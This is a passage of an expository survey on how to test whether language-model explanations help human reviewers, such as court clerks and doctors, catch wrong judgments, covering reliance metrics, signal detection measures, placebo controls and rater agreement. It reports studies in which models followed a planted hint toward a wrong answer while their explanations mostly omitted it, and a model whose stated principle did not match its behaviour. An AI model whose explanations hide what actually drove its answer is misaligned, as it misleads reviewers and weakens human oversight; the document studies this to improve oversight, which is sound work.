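# Testing explanations of language-model judgments with human reviewers in law and medicine

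## Judgments, explanations and the people who check them

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce judgments on legal files and medical cases, usually with an explanation in ordinary prose. A person then reads both and decides whether the judgment should stand. Researchers study whether reading the explanations helps people notice more of the wrong judgments, find the mistakes behind them, and get those judgments changed.

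Professionals already use such tools, but mostly only occasionally. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the US federal judges who answered a 2025 survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Only 112 of the 502 judges asked had answered, and fewer than one in four respondents use the tools daily or weekly, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026).

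A court clerk in California might review a case in which a company has bought an old credit-card debt and sued the debtor. The debtor has not answered, and the company now wants a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a contest. The clerk must check, among other things, that the company sued within four years of the last payment. The screen shows the verdict "Satisfied" and a short explanation that the complaint dates the last payment to December 4, 2022, with a link to the sentence that says so. The quotation is accurate, but the account statement attached to the company's sworn declaration records no payment after March 2019. The company sued in 2024, so the claim came too late and the verdict is wrong.

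The mistake is invented, but the screen is modelled on a real tool, the Default Assistant. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built it with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County and tested it on law students, as they report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Attorneys at that court have about four minutes per case to verify over a dozen requirements, and the files in the study averaged about 55 pages.

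The clerk is the reviewer, the person who sees the judgment and must accept, reject or change it. The debtor is the decision subject, the person the judgment is about. Only 6% of defendants in that court's debt cases respond, so if the reviewer misses the error, probably nobody else will catch it, and the debtor may lose part of each pay cheque.

"LLM judgment" can mean a model's verdict on a case or the grade it gives to a piece of text, often one written by another model. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 134 studies of such grading in medicine. In an easy example from *From Small to Large* (2026), the answer key was "CRISPR", a model answered "CRISPR-Cas9", and the grading model accepted the answer because both names refer to the same gene-editing tool. A human expert then rated the verdict and the reason separately.

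Rating verdicts and reasons separately is useful because graders can reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM graders with clinicians on whether chatbot answers to medical questions left out something important. In one example, the clinician and the model both called an answer incomplete, the clinician because it didn't warn about weights that could drop on the abdomen, and the model because it didn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. When clinicians and models agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases.

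### The forms an explanation takes

The most common form is probably the post-hoc explanation, a justification written after the answer is fixed. It can be written by a different system from the one that gave the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) took answers from DeepSeek R1 for a user study and had a different model, DeepSeek V3, argue that they were correct, which produced text that reads like any other explanation.

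A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces before its answer. Readers seldom see it in full. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display what appear to be summaries, and Anthropic states in its developer documentation that the visible text is never the raw chain of thought. Even the raw text would not be a reliable guide to how the model reached its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still gave accurate answers.

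Cited passages give the reader something to check. The Default Assistant first picks out quotations from the file, then searches for each one in the original documents and discards any it cannot find. It then writes a verdict and an explanation from the remaining quotations. This procedure guards against invented quotations, but not against the clerk's problem, a genuine quotation from the wrong document.

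Other designs show several options. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) applies a system called ArgEval to an aggressive brain tumour. ArgEval scores the possible treatments so that a doctor can rank them. A language model draws arguments for and against each treatment from clinical guidelines, and each argument has a starting strength and a condition. One objection, for instance, counts only if the tumour involves a critical brain region or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of general fitness. The program drops the arguments whose conditions the patient does not meet and combines the rest by a fixed calculation. Palod and colleagues also tested a version that gives arguments for and against a single answer in simple prose, without scores.

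### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the judgment. It is plausible to the extent that a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful or correct.

A model's explanation can sound plausible without showing what led to its answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models from 2025 100 medical exam questions, which the models answered correctly 86% to 92% of the time. When the researchers added a line to the prompt naming a wrong option as the correct one, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. This is not very surprising, since the models are trained to follow instructions. It is more troubling that explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's did so only about half the time. A doctor reading an explanation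 that omitted the hint would have had no sign of where the answer came from.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 exam questions without hints and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. In a case about a newborn, GPT-4o-mini kept its answer when they deleted the facial abnormalities but changed it when they deleted the heart defect, so they counted only the heart defect as a real cause of the answer. Overall, only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed this test.

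That number is unreliable and could be wrong in either direction. If a case description contains several clues that each suffice, removing any one of them changes nothing, even if the model used them all. Answers also flipped when the researchers only reworded the questions. OpenBioLLM, a small medical model, did this about half the time, more often than when they deleted a concept it had cited (28%). In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) think deletion tests suit language models badly in general, because a model can ignore the text it is given and rely on what it learned in training.

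*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. It tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model finds heart disease in one patient and not in another who differs only in age, a faithful explanation should have mentioned age. Across 18 models, the explanations did improve predictions, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the predictions that were otherwise wrong. But some explanations were badly misleading. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 stayed on course, although four men would die, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. The observers were also language models, so it is still unclear whether a doctor or a clerk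 would benefit as much.

Faithful explanations can also fail to convince. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, extracted the passages that drove a model's predictions about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The passages scored well on faithfulness but differed substantially from the reasons that legal experts would give. Such a mismatch is useful for a reviewer to know about. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that medical terminology may persuade a patient while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning.

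Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Worledge and colleagues aimed instead for explanations that a reader can verify against the file. For a single case, verifiability seems the better target, because the clerk can confirm the date of the last payment from the account statement, whatever happened inside the model. Faithfulness matters more when the reviewer wants to predict how the system will handle the next file, or to fix the system.

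### The reviewer's mistakes and remedies

If the clerk accepts the model's wrong verdict on the four-year limit, that is overreliance. Rejecting a right verdict is underreliance. Neither rate means much alone, because a clerk can avoid overreliance by rejecting every verdict, or underreliance by accepting every one. The useful skill is discrimination, the ability to accept right verdicts and reject wrong ones.

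To diagnose an error, a reviewer has to find the step, fact or rule that made the verdict wrong. A clerk may sense that something is wrong and still not find it. In a user test for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), sixteen participants had to judge a model's reasoning, locate the error and work out why it had happened. One of them, a mathematics student, had to examine a trace of 97 steps.

The debtor instead needs contestability, the possibility of challenging a judgment on relevant grounds and having it reversed if it is wrong. Here the relevant ground would be the 2019 payment. Recourse is advice on what to change about one's situation to get a different result, such as paying down a balance before applying for a loan again. It takes the present decision as valid, so it does not help a person the system has judged wrongly.

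In user-guided correction, a person changes a model's judgment by changing the facts, reasons or weights it works with. In ArgEval, a doctor can correct a detail that the program misread in the patient's record, add an argument, or lower the strength of one that seems overrated. Correcting a detail affects one patient, while changing a shared argument affects every later patient who meets its condition. This spares doctors from fixing the same mistake repeatedly, but it would also spread a bad correction.

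### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers still sort tests of explanations by a scheme from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote it before today's chatbots existed, with decision trees and similar models in mind.

The cheapest tests, called "functionally grounded", involve no people. Researchers compute a proxy for quality, such as how few factors a model uses or how often deleting a cited concept changes the answer. In "human-grounded" tests, people, often lay people, do simplified tasks, such as picking the better of two explanations or reading an explanation and predicting the model's output. In "application-grounded" tests, domain experts do the real job, such as diagnosing patients, and an explanation counts as good if it helps them do the job better, perhaps by catching more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim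 also wanted these tests to include a demanding comparison with explanations written by humans.

They recommended replacing experiments with people with computed measures mainly where such experiments had already validated the type of model, or would be premature or unethical. Much later work has skipped the validation with people. Mayne and colleagues' prediction test, for example, is a classic human-grounded task in which language models take the place of the human participants.

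Few studies involve experts. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cite a review of 213 cardiac studies of explainable AI, in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% relied on feedback from health professionals. Feedback is also weaker evidence than performance. Haas and colleagues had hoped to run an application-grounded test, but their early-warning system for heart failure was still a prototype, so they interviewed 15 professionals about sample explanations. Such interviews show what clinicians find clear or satisfying, which is close to plausibility, but they cannot show whether anyone would have caught a false alarm.

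### Why law and medicine are hard cases

People can lose wages, homes or their health because of mistakes in these fields, and a study needs a way to decide what counts as a mistake. Exam questions come with a reference answer, which a study treats as correct when it scores participants, but real files do not. Worledge and colleagues had three law students label each case and took the majority view. On one requirement, whether sworn evidence backed the balance claimed, chance-corrected agreement between the labellers was only 0.50 out of a maximum of 1.

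Official records are not a safe substitute. Namazov and colleagues found that, in one widely available set of human rights cases, only 652 of the 3,549 training examples listed as "no violation" were listed correctly. In most of the others, the court had ruled the complaint inadmissible without deciding it. In medicine, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) puts agreement between physicians on complex tasks such as diagnosis at 0.569 to 0.730, where 1 would be perfect. With labels like these, a study may record some of its reviewers' defensible disagreements with the label as overreliance.

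Better labels and better tests both need experts, who are scarce. Namazov and colleagues needed four lawyers and twelve trial decisions just to write their rating instructions, and then a single expert rated the passages from ten cases. Lay people may not be able to replace experts. When Afolabi and colleagues had five doctors and ten lay people rate three models' answers to patients' questions, the doctors' scores clearly distinguished the chatbots, while the lay raters scored them about the same.

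Judges and doctors also have to give reasons. A judge owes the parties grounds that a higher court can examine, and a doctor must be able to justify a treatment to the patient. A reviewer who copies the model's explanation into the record makes it the official reason for the decision, even if that explanation had little to do with how the model reached its verdict. Haas and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-risk systems, which often include clinical ones, so that users can interpret an output correctly and step in when necessary.

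## What a rigorous study has to measure

An explanation should help a reviewer accept a model's right judgments and reject its wrong ones. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this kind of practical help "utility" and distinguishes it from plausibility and faithfulness. A reviewer may reject a wrong judgment without knowing what is wrong with it, or know what is wrong and still fail to get it changed, so a study needs to measure separately whether reviewers reject wrong judgments, identify the errors, and get the judgments changed.

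### Acceptance

The simplest measure needs two facts about each judgment: whether it was right, and whether the reviewer accepted it.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgment is right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| Judgment is wrong | Overreliance | Error caught |

The overreliance rate is a share of the wrong judgments only, and the underreliance rate a share of the right ones.

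Take an invented reviewer who checks 100 judgments, 80 of them right, first without explanations and then, on equally hard files, with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right judgments accepted, of 80 | 68 | 78 |
| Wrong judgments accepted, of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Errors caught, of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Accuracy of the final decisions | 80% | 82% |

With the explanations, the reviewer catches 4 errors instead of 12, so the overreliance rate doubles from 40% to 80%. The reviewer also rejects 10 fewer right judgments, which lowers the underreliance rate from 15% to 2.5%. Because those 10 judgments outnumber the 8 additional missed errors, accuracy still rises by two points, and a study that reported only accuracy would make the explanations look like a modest success.

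The explanations do more harm than good if accepting a wrong judgment is more than 1.25 times as harmful as rejecting a right one (10 divided by 8). In the debt case the ratio is probably far higher, because the debtor may lose wages if the clerk wrongly accepts a verdict of "Satisfied", while the company has to send better papers or wait for another review if the clerk wrongly rejects one.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how much accuracy a reviewer can gain by accepting more, with no insight at all. If the model is right a share p of the time, and the reviewer blindly accepts a share A of its judgments, then

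expected accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p).

A blind reviewer accepts answers at the same rate as the invented reviewer, but regardless of whether they are right. If the model is right 80% of the time and explanations raise that rate from 76% to 94%, the blind reviewer's expected accuracy rises from 65.6% to 76.4%. The invented reviewer's lead over the blind reviewer shrinks from 14.4 percentage points without explanations to 5.6 with them.

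Accuracy is still the usual measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and only 8 underreliance.

Composite scores can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a score for "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, so the gain must have come from cases where the advice was right.

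### The person's own first answer

Suppose the clerk would have missed the account statement anyway. The clerk then accepts a wrong verdict, but the model did not talk the clerk into it. To separate persuasion from mere agreement, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have each person answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and compute two rates:

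- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person stood firm.

A perfect reviewer scores 1 on both. Someone who always gives in scores 1 and 0.

In the experiment, 200 people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the program. The highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant increase, and left RSR about the same (71.9% and 69.5%). It seems to have helped people correct their own mistakes without making them much more likely to accept the program's mistakes. But their final accuracy, 56.3%, was not significantly better than their initial accuracy.

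One rate can also improve while the other worsens, so studies should report both. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to right advice more often than people who saw only the influential features, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adds a single ratio, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. This ratio doesn't show how often reviewers follow advice overall. A reviewer who follows 90% of right advice and 45% of wrong advice scores 2, and so does one who follows 20% and 10%.

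Two older measures of reliance don't account for whether the advice was any good. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to match the advice, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards it on a continuous scale.

Asking for a first answer has drawbacks, though. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to that answer, and that many real jobs don't include this step. The clerk with four minutes per case sees the verdict straight away, so an experiment that made the clerk decide beforehand would test a different job.

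RAIR and RSR also leave out every case where the person and the model initially agree. If the clerk and the model both overlook the 2019 payment, the case counts towards neither rate, although the debtor still loses. The two-by-two table counts it as overreliance. I would not treat either definition as the correct one, because they measure different things, but a court that wants to know how many bad judgments get through needs the table.

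*Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates how often people accepted right and wrong AI advice when they had seen it from the start and so gave no first answer of their own. It does this by comparing their decisions with those of a control group that had no AI. This method works for groups but cannot show which individuals changed their decisions. It is also uncommon, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected first answers.

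### Discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the ability to sort judgments from the general readiness to accept them. The measure of sorting ability is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right judgments accepted) − z(share of wrong judgments accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 85% becomes about 1.04. A reviewer who accepts right and wrong judgments equally often has a d′ of 0, whether that reviewer accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing. The readiness to accept is the criterion, c:

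c = −½ × [z(share of right judgments accepted) + z(share of wrong judgments accepted)]

When accepting counts as the "yes" response, a lower c means that the reviewer accepts more readily. For the invented reviewer the figures are:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right judgments accepted | 68/80 = 85%, z = 1.04 | 78/80 = 97.5%, z = 1.96 |
| Wrong judgments accepted | 8/20 = 40%, z = −0.25 | 16/20 = 80%, z = 0.84 |
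| d′ | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| c | −0.39 | −1.40 |

So accuracy rose while discrimination fell. The fall in d′ is too small to distinguish from chance with 100 files from one reviewer, but the shift in the criterion is much larger. The explanations mostly made this reviewer readier to say yes, and perhaps also slightly worse at telling the files apart. A warning might restore the old criterion, but improving discrimination requires better evidence or more skill.

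Not every index gives the same result. Schoeffer and colleagues propose one called Q, which measures where a reviewer's accuracy falls between the worst and the best possible at the same acceptance rate. For the invented reviewer, Q rises from 0.60 to 0.67. The reviewer now rejects only six judgments, but four of those rejections are correct, compared with 12 of 24 before. If a paper reports all four counts, readers can compute whichever index they prefer.

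*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar separation in terms of payoffs. Its benchmark is a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It divides the human's shortfall from that benchmark into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from failing to tell the cases apart. This is useful when a study can quantify the harm from each kind of mistake.

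People's criterion can shift with no visible change in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without explanations, and some explored the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, and the shift was largest among those who also saw explanations (c was 0.34 lower than for people working alone, compared with 0.19 lower for recommendations without explanations). Knowledge of the subject improved d′ but did not prevent the shift.

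Benk and Miller's d′ measures how well people detected a theme, not how well they told correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Researchers should state which of the two they are measuring. Only theme detection can be compared with the performance of people working without AI, because those people have no advice to accept or reject.

The measure can also change how a result looks. Palod and colleagues conclude that arguments for and against an answer were the only kind of explanation that really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their published acceptance rates give a less clear picture:

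| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

The reasoning trace and the two-sided arguments produced about the same d′. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers with the two-sided arguments, because these barely changed people's readiness to accept an answer, while the trace increased it. With 25 participants per version and eight problems each, none of these values is precise.

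Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, d′ has no finite value for a reviewer who catches every error. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, adding 0.5 to the count of "yes" responses and 1 to the number of cases. A reviewer who accepts none of 20 wrong judgments then has an acceptance rate of 0.5/21, or 2.4%. When each reviewer sees only a few errors, the correction can noticeably affect the result.

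### Error diagnosis

The clerk might reject the "Satisfied" verdict only because the complaint looks sloppy, and the two-by-two table would record a success. To score diagnosis, a study can ask four questions about each judgment:

1. Is anything wrong?
2. Which step, fact or rule is wrong?
3. Why is it wrong?
4. What should replace it?

For the debt file, the full answer is that the verdict is wrong, that the last-payment date is the faulty fact, that the model relied on the complaint although the account statement showed a different date, and that the correct date is March 2019, which makes the claim too late. Researchers should write down which answers they will accept before anyone takes part, and scorers should not know which explanation a participant saw. Researchers should score each part of the answer separately, because a clerk who simply redoes the work may find the right date without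 discovering why the model missed it.

The choice of denominator also matters when measuring whether reviewers can locate errors. Suppose the invented reviewer catches 12 of the 20 errors without explanations and locates 4 of them, but catches only 4 with explanations and locates all 4. The share of caught errors that the reviewer locates rises from 33% to 100%, but the share of all errors stays at 20%, so the explanations have not increased the number located. The first share rises only because the reviewer now misses most of the errors that were hard to locate.

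Reviewers should answer the same questions about right judgments as about wrong ones. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds fault with everything will seem good at diagnosing errors. The study should also include some right judgments with faulty explanations. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension of Schemmer's scheme that allows an answer and its explanation to be right or wrong independently. A reviewer who spots a bad reason behind a right verdict has found a real fault, but a form that offers only "accept" and "reject" has no place to record it.

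### Contestation and correction

When the decision subject can challenge a judgment, researchers need to observe that person as well as the reviewer. They need to measure the shares of wrong and right judgments that people challenge, whether their grounds are valid, and how many of the resulting reversals are correct. They also need to report which kinds of challenge they allowed, from a request for a second look to a dispute over particular facts or rules.

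Suppose people challenge 10 of 20 wrong judgments and 8 of 80 right ones, and the reviewer reverses 6 of the wrong ones and 2 of the right ones. Three quarters of the reversals are correct, but 14 of the 20 wrong judgments still stand, including 10 that no one challenged. So few defendants respond in the Los Angeles debt cases that a study of only the challenged judgments would miss nearly all of the cases.

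A study needs to score the grounds of a challenge separately from its outcome, because people can win even when the reasons they give are bad. If a debtor complains that the company was rude, and the clerk happens to notice the 2019 payment, the reversal is correct but the explanation may have contributed nothing. The explanation helped if the debtor read it, saw the date and could say that the date was wrong.

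To measure correction, researchers should count how many wrong judgments it fixes and how many right ones it spoils. A model that changes its answer whenever a user objects would fix every wrong judgment the user disputed, but it would also spoil every right one, so participants must have the chance to "correct" judgments that were already right. Researchers should also rerun the model without any correction, since its answer may change anyway.

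Some corrections also affect later cases. The clerk might tell the tool to prefer account statements to complaints whenever the two disagree about a payment date. That fixes this file, but it could cause an error in one where the statement leaves out a recent payment. A study can check for such errors by running the tool before and after the change on files that weren't used to make it. If the change corrects 12 later judgments and makes 9 others wrong, the net gain is 3. A study that tested only the original file would have reported a success and missed the 9 new errors.

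Published experiments give little guidance on any of this. Raees and Papangelis list people's ability to contest or change an AI's advice among the field's under-explored topics.

### Time, confidence and abstention

Explanations take time to read. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation, and were not significantly more accurate. The extra time matters to a court that has four minutes per case. Studies should report time separately for the model's right and wrong judgments, because a useful explanation might let reviewers get through the right ones quickly and spend the time saved on doubtful ones.

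Confidence is well calibrated if reviewers are right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. But the invented reviewer without explanations could be perfectly calibrated by claiming to be 80% sure of every decision, which wouldn't help a supervisor choose which decisions to check. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so a perfect score is 0. Constant 80% confidence gives that reviewer a score of 0.16. The score would be lower if the reviewer were more confident in the right decisions and less confident in the wrong ones.

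Reviewers should also be able to say that they don't know. A clerk who is unsure about a file and refers it to an attorney has neither accepted nor caught the error in it. *Socially fluent AI* left "not sure" answers out of its d′ calculation and reported them separately. This is better than forcing them into one category, but it can overstate the skill of a reviewer who abstains on all the hard files. Reporting how often reviewers abstain on right and on wrong judgments solves this. Abstention is useful if they refer most of the wrong judgments and few of the right ones.

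### The comparison groups

To show that an explanation caused a change, researchers need to randomly assign reviewers to different versions of the same task. Four versions, or arms, cover the main alternatives.

| Arm | What the reviewer gets | What it helps to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | The file | That reviewers would have done as well alone |
| Judgment only | The file and the verdict | That the verdict, not the explanation, made the difference |
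| Empty explanation | The file, the verdict and uninformative text of equal length | That any text would have had the same effect |
| Real explanation | The file, the verdict and the model's reasons | |

Many studies compare only two conditions. Comparing reviewers who see the model's judgment and its real explanation with reviewers who have no AI shows whether the whole system helps, but not whether the explanation contributes anything. Comparing reviewers who see both with reviewers who see only the judgment comes closer to isolating the explanation's effect. But an explanation also takes time to read and makes the judgment seem more authoritative, and either could affect reviewers' decisions regardless of what the explanation says.

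The empty explanation deals with that last problem. The idea comes from work by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues on "placebic" information. As *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises it, people notice when nobody gives them a reason, but an empty reason may satisfy them unless something prompts them to think about it.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) show why both controls are necessary. They taught online workers two chess tactics with the help of a program that recommended moves. One group got no explanations, another got empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third got informative ones, such as that a pawn was attacking the king and a rook at once. In a later test without help, the group given informative explanations did significantly better than the group given empty ones, but not significantly better than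 the group given none. If the researchers had used only one control, they would have reported either a clear success or no effect, depending on which one they chose.

The researchers suspect that the explanations annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared, while the first group could move on without interruption. An empty explanation causes the same interruption, so comparing it with the real one isolates the effect of the content. The result is fragile because it rests on the 70 people who remained after the researchers removed unfinished and careless attempts. The study also tested only what people learned from good advice and did not test whether they could catch bad advice.

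Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, also used a placebo to test whether an explanation's content matters or whether any text would do. The readers assessed forecasts of a household's electricity use. The real explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and the researchers attribute the rise in confidence to the presence of text, not to its content. But the readers were language models standing in for people, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of the design than for how a clerk would behave.

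A good placebo is harder to write for a legal file, because an explanation borrowed from another case would name the wrong debtor and the clerk would notice at once. Several sentences saying only that the tool has compared the documents with the legal requirement might work, though at full length even those could look suspicious. Researchers should probably test such texts on a few reviewers before relying on them.

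### Equal model accuracy in every arm

The model has to be right equally often in every arm, because its accuracy affects the result even if reviewers behave identically. Suppose the invented reviewer works without explanations, but with a model that is right 90% of the time instead of 80%. The reviewer still accepts 85% of right judgments and 40% of wrong ones, but final accuracy rises from 80% to 82.5%. This 2.5-point gain is larger than the one the explanations seemed to produce in the original example.

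The model's accuracy also limits how much a reviewer can improve on its judgments. Schoeffer and colleagues show that to do better than a model that is right 70% of the time, a reviewer must accept more than 40% of its judgments. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 80%. They also cite evidence that people tend to rely too much on highly skilled systems and too little on weaker ones, so reviewers' behaviour may change with the model's accuracy.

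Asking a language model to reason before it answers can change the answer. If one arm of a study uses a model that explains its verdicts and another uses one that does not, the arms may differ in their verdicts as well as in their text. The safest method is to fix the verdicts first and show the same ones in every arm. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right and four wrong answers, whatever the type of explanation. Schemmer and colleagues used a program that was right 86% of the time, but chose cases so that participants saw it succeed and fail equally often.

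Such a high share of errors gives researchers more mistakes to study, but it is not typical of working systems and it strongly affects some measures. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 43.9% for people who saw only an argument in favour of the answer. If these people still accepted right answers and wrong answers at the rates seen in the study, but the model was right 90% of the time, false trust would drop to about 8%. Overreliance and d′ would not change. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group without explanations, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that one-sided explanations increase it.

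At realistic error rates, reviewers see few errors and may stop looking for them. A study could compare explanations at a high error rate, then test the best one at the rate reviewers would encounter at work.

### Why trust ratings cannot replace behaviour

Trust is the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is what a person does with its advice. Raees and Papangelis note that people may trust a system without checking it, or distrust it but use it because they have to. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained that AI was bad at mathematics but still relied on it, one because nothing else was available at two in the morning.

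Trust in an AI is only loosely related to reliance on its advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often and made less use of the underlying evidence, but trust explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. A higher trust score might therefore mean that people were checking less, which a court or hospital would not want.

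Ratings can also miss changes in behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, average trust was almost identical with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale), although people who got explanations switched to correct advice more often. In the chess study, satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, even though their test scores did.

Ratings are useful for learning whether people understand a screen or would use it, but they are a poor guide to whether an explanation helps anyone catch errors. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful most often, in 83% of responses, although a different model had written them after the AI had answered. The people who read these arguments also accepted more wrong answers than any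 other group.

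## Expert and automated ratings of explanations

Experiments that record reviewers' decisions are slow and expensive. The most common substitute is to have experts or another language model score the explanations for correctness, completeness or clarity. These raters usually know the right answer, which helps them find faults in the explanations, but the clerk has to work out the answer from the file.

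The explanation in the debt case would probably get good marks because it is clear and quotes the complaint accurately. It would lose marks only if the rubric, the list of criteria raters apply, covered the handling of conflicting evidence and the rater had also read the account statement.

### From rubric to agreement statistic

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court assesses such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression and whether the interference had a basis in law, had a legitimate aim, and was proportionate.

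Three senior law students rated the model's assessments of 22 cases. For each case, they saw two assessments side by side, written in response to different prompts. They recorded whether each step was present and scored how comprehensive it was compared with the court's reasoning, from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step. They also scored each assessment as a whole for conciseness.

Every version included almost every step. Comprehensiveness averaged 3.95 when the prompt gave no guidance on legal method and 4.45 when it spelled out the four steps. But the version with guidance predicted the court's ruling in 77% of cases, the same as always answering "violation", while the version without guidance did so in 82%. That difference is a single case, so the guidance didn't clearly harm accuracy, but it didn't visibly improve it either.

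A score also needs to be one that another competent rater would give. Suppose an expert and a model each pass or fail the same 100 explanations:

| | Model passes | Model fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert passes | 82 | 8 |
| Expert fails | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 of the 100, which sounds good. But each of them passes 90%, so they would agree on about 82 even if they passed and failed explanations at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

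κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The value is low because the model passed eight of the ten explanations that the expert failed, which is a serious weakness. The gap between raw agreement and kappa is usually smaller in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

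Correlation, another common statistic, can fail to detect leniency. If one rater scores every explanation one point higher than another rater does, their scores still correlate perfectly. No agreement statistic can show that the raters are right, because two people with the same training may overlook the same error.

### Clear explanations of wrong diagnoses

Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, used ratings to test how a model's explanations change as it is given less information. They prepared five versions of each of 40 rare medical cases. The first was the full case report, and the second left out only the name of the disease. The third also left out the strongest clue to the diagnosis, and the fourth left out the two strongest. For the fifth, clinicians removed or made vague most of the important details, such as the patient's age, the timing of symptoms and findings specific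 to the disease.

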